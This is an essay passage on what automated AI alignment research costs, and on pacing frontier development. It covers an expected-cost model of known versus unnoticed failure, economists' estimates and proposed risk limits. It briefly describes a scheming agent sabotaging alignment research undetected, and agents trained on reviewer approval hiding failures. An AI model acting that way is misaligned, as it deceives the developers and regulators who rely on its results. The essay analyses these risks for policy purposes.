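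Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 would be closer, and he believes the driver needs to stop. He assumes for argument's sake that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, within the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models can continue the capabilities research during each wait.

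*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls on governments to define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. The company would keep using its chips, so it would lose less money than in a pause. The paper also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, to gain more time for managing the risks, and develop technology that would let rivals verify each other's promises. Fist, Khan and colleagues think this strategy will be impossible to carry out if governments don't start preparing until the thresholds are near.

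### The case against slowing down

If AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers expect, delaying it means more people will die. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives this as one reason he opposes a complete stop. His other main reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If the most careful companies hold back, the least careful ones can take the lead, and they may spend even less on alignment.

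There are also good reasons to distrust companies that ask for limits on their own industry. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' worries are sincere, but that cheaper open-weight models threaten their business. Freedom Bunker quotes a start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that only established companies could afford the lawyers to comply with such rules, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce them. These are arguments about who should write the rules and how. They don't change how long alignment research would take, even if every company that wanted more time for it stood to profit.

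Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this would accelerate capabilities or how severe the risks would be. They also worry that governments would regulate badly.

Because the bet depends on AI capable enough to do the research, developers would have to decide when to pause. If they had paused in mid-2026, they would have had agents that did well on scored problems and failed at open-ended ones. Pausing too late means relying on agents that may already be dangerous, and nobody knows how long the useful period in between will last. A waiting period for each new model handles this better than a single long pause, because alignment researchers keep getting better agents to work with.

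Others think the current proposals are far too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and he doesn't believe they can. If he is right, a company could keep every promise in Amodei's essay and still run out of time.

### December 2026

As of the start of December, Anthropic's next model is due to begin training in January. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Not all of its competitors have slowed down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of them on 18 November. Investors are also funding companies that want AI to improve itself. One of them, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $650 million, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI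 top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with Amodei about the principle. He wrote in September that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", as Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* reports, and that auditors, governments or international bodies could eventually enforce common standards. For now, each company decides for itself how long to wait and how many of its agents to assign to alignment research.

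## What alignment costs if the plan fails

A company that assigns agents to alignment research can estimate what they will cost, but it can't be sure they will succeed, and a failure could cost far more.

### Success, known failure and unnoticed failure

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. If people and agents find no way to align the next model, the developer knows this and can hold the model back. If the research contains errors that nobody catches, the developer believes it has succeeded and deploys a misaligned model. The same would happen if a scheming agent sabotaged the research and the developer never discovered it.

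The developer pays the compute bill, B, whatever happens. If it knows that the research has failed, it also pays D, the cost of delaying the system or giving it up. If it wrongly believes that the research has worked, it instead suffers L, the loss from deploying a misaligned system. With u as the chance of known failure and v as the chance of unnoticed failure:

expected cost = B + uD + vL

Suppose B is 10, D is 500 and L is 10,000, with a 30% chance of known failure and a 10% chance of unnoticed failure. These numbers are invented. The research then has a 60% chance of success, and the expected cost is:

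10 + (0.3 × 500) + (0.1 × 10,000) = 10 + 150 + 1,000 = 1,160

The compute bill is less than 1% of the expected cost. If each unit is $100 million, the bill is $1 billion, as in the earlier hypothetical project, and the expected cost is $116 billion.

The formula leaves out the alignment tax, which the developer still incurs after a success. The term u should include the chance that a developer finds a method that works but fails to recognise it, because the developer would then hold the system back anyway. D could be anything from a few weeks of lost sales to many years without the technology. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

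### When more research makes things worse

Suppose the developer doubles its compute bill from 10 to 20. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which failures the extra research prevents.

| Effect of the extra research | Known failure | Unnoticed failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (the bill is still 10) | 30% | 10% | 1,160 |
| Some known failures become successes | 20% | 10% | 1,120 |
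| Some unnoticed failures become successes | 30% | 5% | 670 |
| All unnoticed failures become known | 40% | 0% | 220 |
| Some known failures become unnoticed | 20% | 20% | 2,120 |

The fourth row has the lowest cost, although the research is no more likely to succeed than it was at the start. The developer has only become better at recognising failure. In this example, it should spend its next dollar on checking results rather than producing more of them.

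Bowkis and colleagues worry about the case in the last row, which training agents on reviewers' approval could cause. The developer would then see fewer disappointing results but face a higher chance of disaster.

More research will often turn some known failures into successes and others into unnoticed failures. Each new success saves 500, while each new unnoticed failure adds 9,500, because the developer loses 10,000 instead of 500. One unnoticed failure therefore cancels out 19 successes. If more than one in 20 of the apparent new successes is actually an unnoticed failure, the extra research does more harm than good, even if the compute is free.

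A developer that knew the odds would deploy the model only if the chance of misalignment was below the same ratio, D ÷ L, which is 5% in the original example. There, the research really succeeds 60% of the time and falsely appears to succeed another 10%, so after an apparent success the chance that the model is misaligned is one in seven, or about 14%. Deploying it then has an expected loss of about 1,430, compared with a loss of 500 from holding it back, so the developer would hold it back. But unnoticed errors also distort the developer's estimate of the odds, so it might believe that the risk is 1% and deploy the model.

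### The compute bill is the cost given success

An alignment tax calculated by multiplying the price of a researcher-hour by the number of hours includes only the cost of finding a method, assuming the research succeeds. If the chance of unnoticed failure doubled from 10% to 20%, the expected cost in the example would rise by 1,000, but this estimate would not change.

Drug companies face a simpler version of the problem. If each trial costs $50 million and one drug in ten works, a company spends about $500 million for every drug it can sell, so it would be misleading to put the cost of a new drug at $50 million. The $500 million also leaves out failures the company doesn't notice. A harmful drug that passed its trial could cost far more than all the trials together.

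D and L are costs of the alignment problem rather than of the research, since a developer with no research programme would still have to choose between holding its system back and risking a disaster. The plan should therefore be judged by comparing B, its own cost, with the amount it takes off the rest of the expected cost. An estimate of what alignment will cost still needs the whole sum.

### What economists have assumed

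Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated how much society should spend on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. (It also makes the L of $1 trillion in the example equivalent to only 100,000 deaths, so L could be far larger.)

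The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones assumes that it reduces the risk in this way:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and α measures how effective the spending is. In his main case, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, or about $13,400 per American, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

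Jones doesn't claim to know these values, so he ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. In his model, society should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, as a multiple of annual GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending would not be worthwhile if it were five times less effective.

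In this model, spending can be useless, but it can never increase the risk. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed, so nobody can respond to a failure by holding it back. His estimate therefore has no equivalent of D, and more spending can only lower v. In his main case, spending lowers the risk by just 0.33 percentage points, so the benefit would disappear if the same research made developers confident enough to take an extra 0.33 points of risk. Jones makes a good case for heavy spending on safety measures whose results people can check, but a weaker one for research that could mislead them.

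Growiec and Prettner make a different simplification in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They compare a risky future with one in which AI is certain to turn out well but everyone gives up a fraction of their consumption every year. Even with very low estimates of the danger, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption. But this is the value of a guarantee, and no such guarantee exists. They also find that in their baseline, with a single risk of extinction when AI takes over, society should develop transformative AI only if that risk is below 0.28%. The 14% risk in the example is about 50 times higher.

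The closest thing to a published estimate of the alignment tax on superhuman AI is probably a model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. It covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are illustrative numbers from the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

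In one version, the company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. In the main scenario, catastrophe is still slightly more likely than not, so giving up 11.5% of services does not secure alignment.

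Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a more cautious company that first uses all its computing power for safety research and develops more capable models only later. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts development a year late, it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and continue to use the rest for safety. In the case Gan emphasises, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8% and reduces the value of five years of customer services by 13%.

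The result depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan calls the "one number that nobody knows". Suppose a regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and lets the company fall at most 12 months behind its original 18-month schedule, so it has 30 months in total. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the limit allows, so the company would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take about 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could satisfy both rules.

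Gan's model is a useful account of known failure because it includes both the harm from delay and the possibility that research is too slow. Productivity in the model can't fall below zero, though, so safety research can fail to protect people but can't make them wrongly believe they are safe. Neither Jones nor Gan includes that outcome, which contributes 1,000 of the 1,160 in the example.

### Whether the plan gives false reassurance

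Critics worry that a plan that looks inexpensive gives companies an excuse to keep building. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, Liron Shapira, a start-up founder, responded with an opinion piece in The Information headlined *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Some critics expect that a company will get its current models to behave well, declare alignment solved and move on to much more powerful models.

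Whether the plan does harm depends on what developers would do without it. With the invented figures, a developer that holds its system back loses 500. If it instead adopts the plan and trusts the results, its expected loss more than doubles, to 1,160. For a developer that would otherwise deploy a system with a 50% chance of being misaligned, the plan reduces the expected loss from 5,000 to 1,160.

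Christiano estimates the risk of an AI takeover at close to 50% if developers build powerful AI as quickly and easily as they can. He stresses that no quantitative model supports the figure and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. If we use 50% as an example, the plan raises the expected loss only if developers would otherwise have held back more than about 85% of the time. That is hard to believe, because their pauses in 2026 lasted weeks or months.

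Critics reply that a developer may be less willing to hold back if it has a plan to show to governments and investors. A government might stop a company that admitted it had no idea how to control its next model, but let the company continue if it promised that a million automated researchers would find out. The plan could then be part of the reason that holding back looks unlikely. Nobody outside the companies can measure how often this happens.

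Defenders of the bet think there may be no better option. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* raises the concern that human researchers are too slow and too few. If they are, people will have to hold back AI development or automate the research. This is a strong argument for doing the research, but not for trusting the results. In the example, a developer could run the whole programme and still hold its system back at a total cost of 510, less than half of what it would expect to pay if it deployed after every apparent success.

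Research that fails to produce a solution can still be valuable. Shortening the delay enough to halve D would reduce the expected cost by 75, while finding better ways to contain a misaligned system would reduce it by 500 if they halved L. Partial results are therefore worth most when they limit the damage from a failure that nobody noticed in time.

Defenders also point out that a recognised failure is evidence for stopping. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is too hard to solve within the next few years. Suppose also that a serious research programme would fail 90% of the time if alignment is too hard, and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the programme fails, the government should raise its estimate from 50% to about 82%.

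But an underfunded programme would probably fail whether or not alignment is too hard. If its chance of failure was 90% when alignment is too hard and 80% when it isn't, failing would raise the estimated probability that alignment is too hard only from 50% to 53%. OpenAI's Superalignment team was reportedly short of computing power and closed within a year, so its failure is very weak evidence about whether alignment can be solved. Failure would be stronger evidence if developers had funded the research properly.

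### What to promise before the results arrive

The example's cost of 500 for a known failure assumes that the developer holds its system back. The developer may be reluctant to do this after years of work, with customers waiting. Zvi quotes Christiano as expecting that slowing down in the middle of rapid AI progress would be "very costly and painful" for companies.

The developer's interests may also differ from everyone else's, because it bears most of the loss from a delay, while the loss from a misaligned superintelligence would fall mostly on other people. If it bore all of D but only 1% of L, it would lose 500 by holding back and 100 by deploying a system that was certain to be misaligned. Jones mentions such "huge externalities" as a reason to expect a bad outcome without government intervention, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

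A developer should decide what would count as failure before it sees the results. It could set the highest risk of misalignment it will accept and the date by which the research must meet that standard. It should also choose who makes the decision, preferably people who lose nothing by announcing a failure. If it waits for the results, it can treat almost any ambiguous finding as a reason to continue.

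The promise also has to cover what the company does with a model it holds back. The company could still use the model to build a more capable one, so the promise should rule that out. The company must also protect the model from theft. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI held back for safety reasons would have a good chance of leaking or being stolen, and Patel reports that Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. In the example, even a 5% chance that a thief deploys the model adds 500 to the cost of a known failure, doubling it.

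Older models will still be in use, and they may be dangerous too. Gan distinguishes the risk of running an existing model, which accumulates every month, from the risk of building a stronger one, which depends on how much more capable the new model is. A pause in development prevents only the second. A developer whose alignment research has failed should therefore say whether it would restrict or withdraw its current models.

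OpenAI's 2023 announcement didn't commit the company to withholding a system, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to slow down or stop.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a hypothetical AI project run by the US government continually assess whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and remain able to abandon rapid development if the evidence suggests that it can't be done safely.

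The most specific rules are in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options for regulators:

- a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish;
- a rule that companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
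- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

Only the limit on risk responds directly to whether alignment research is working. Gan compares it with rules that fix how a company divides its computing power. If safety research turns out to be unproductive, the next model under fixed shares arrives on the same schedule but is more dangerous. Under a limit on risk, the company has to slow down, and it moves the freed computing power into safety research. In the example, a limit on risk makes the developer accept D rather than risk L.

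The proposed 1% limit is not strict. If three companies each took a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for a year, the total risk would be about 30%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% is enormous by the standards of aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The larger weakness of a risk limit is that someone has to estimate the risk correctly. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors, and thinks an institution that could resist would be hard to build. If the companies succeeded, or if the assessors relied on research with hidden errors, a dangerous model would pass. A strict limit could make this more likely, because a company that would lose a year by reporting a failure has a strong reason to avoid finding one.

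Rules that depend on what a model can do avoid part of this problem. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes thresholds for automated AI research that would apply whether or not a company's alignment research appeared to have succeeded. But these thresholds could also delay a safe model.

Developers may be able to commit to a division of their computing power before they know how well safety research works. Gan tested rules that fix this division in advance, and in most cases they did nearly as well as choosing it later with full knowledge. The exception was safety research that also makes AI more capable, which includes much of what automated researchers would do.
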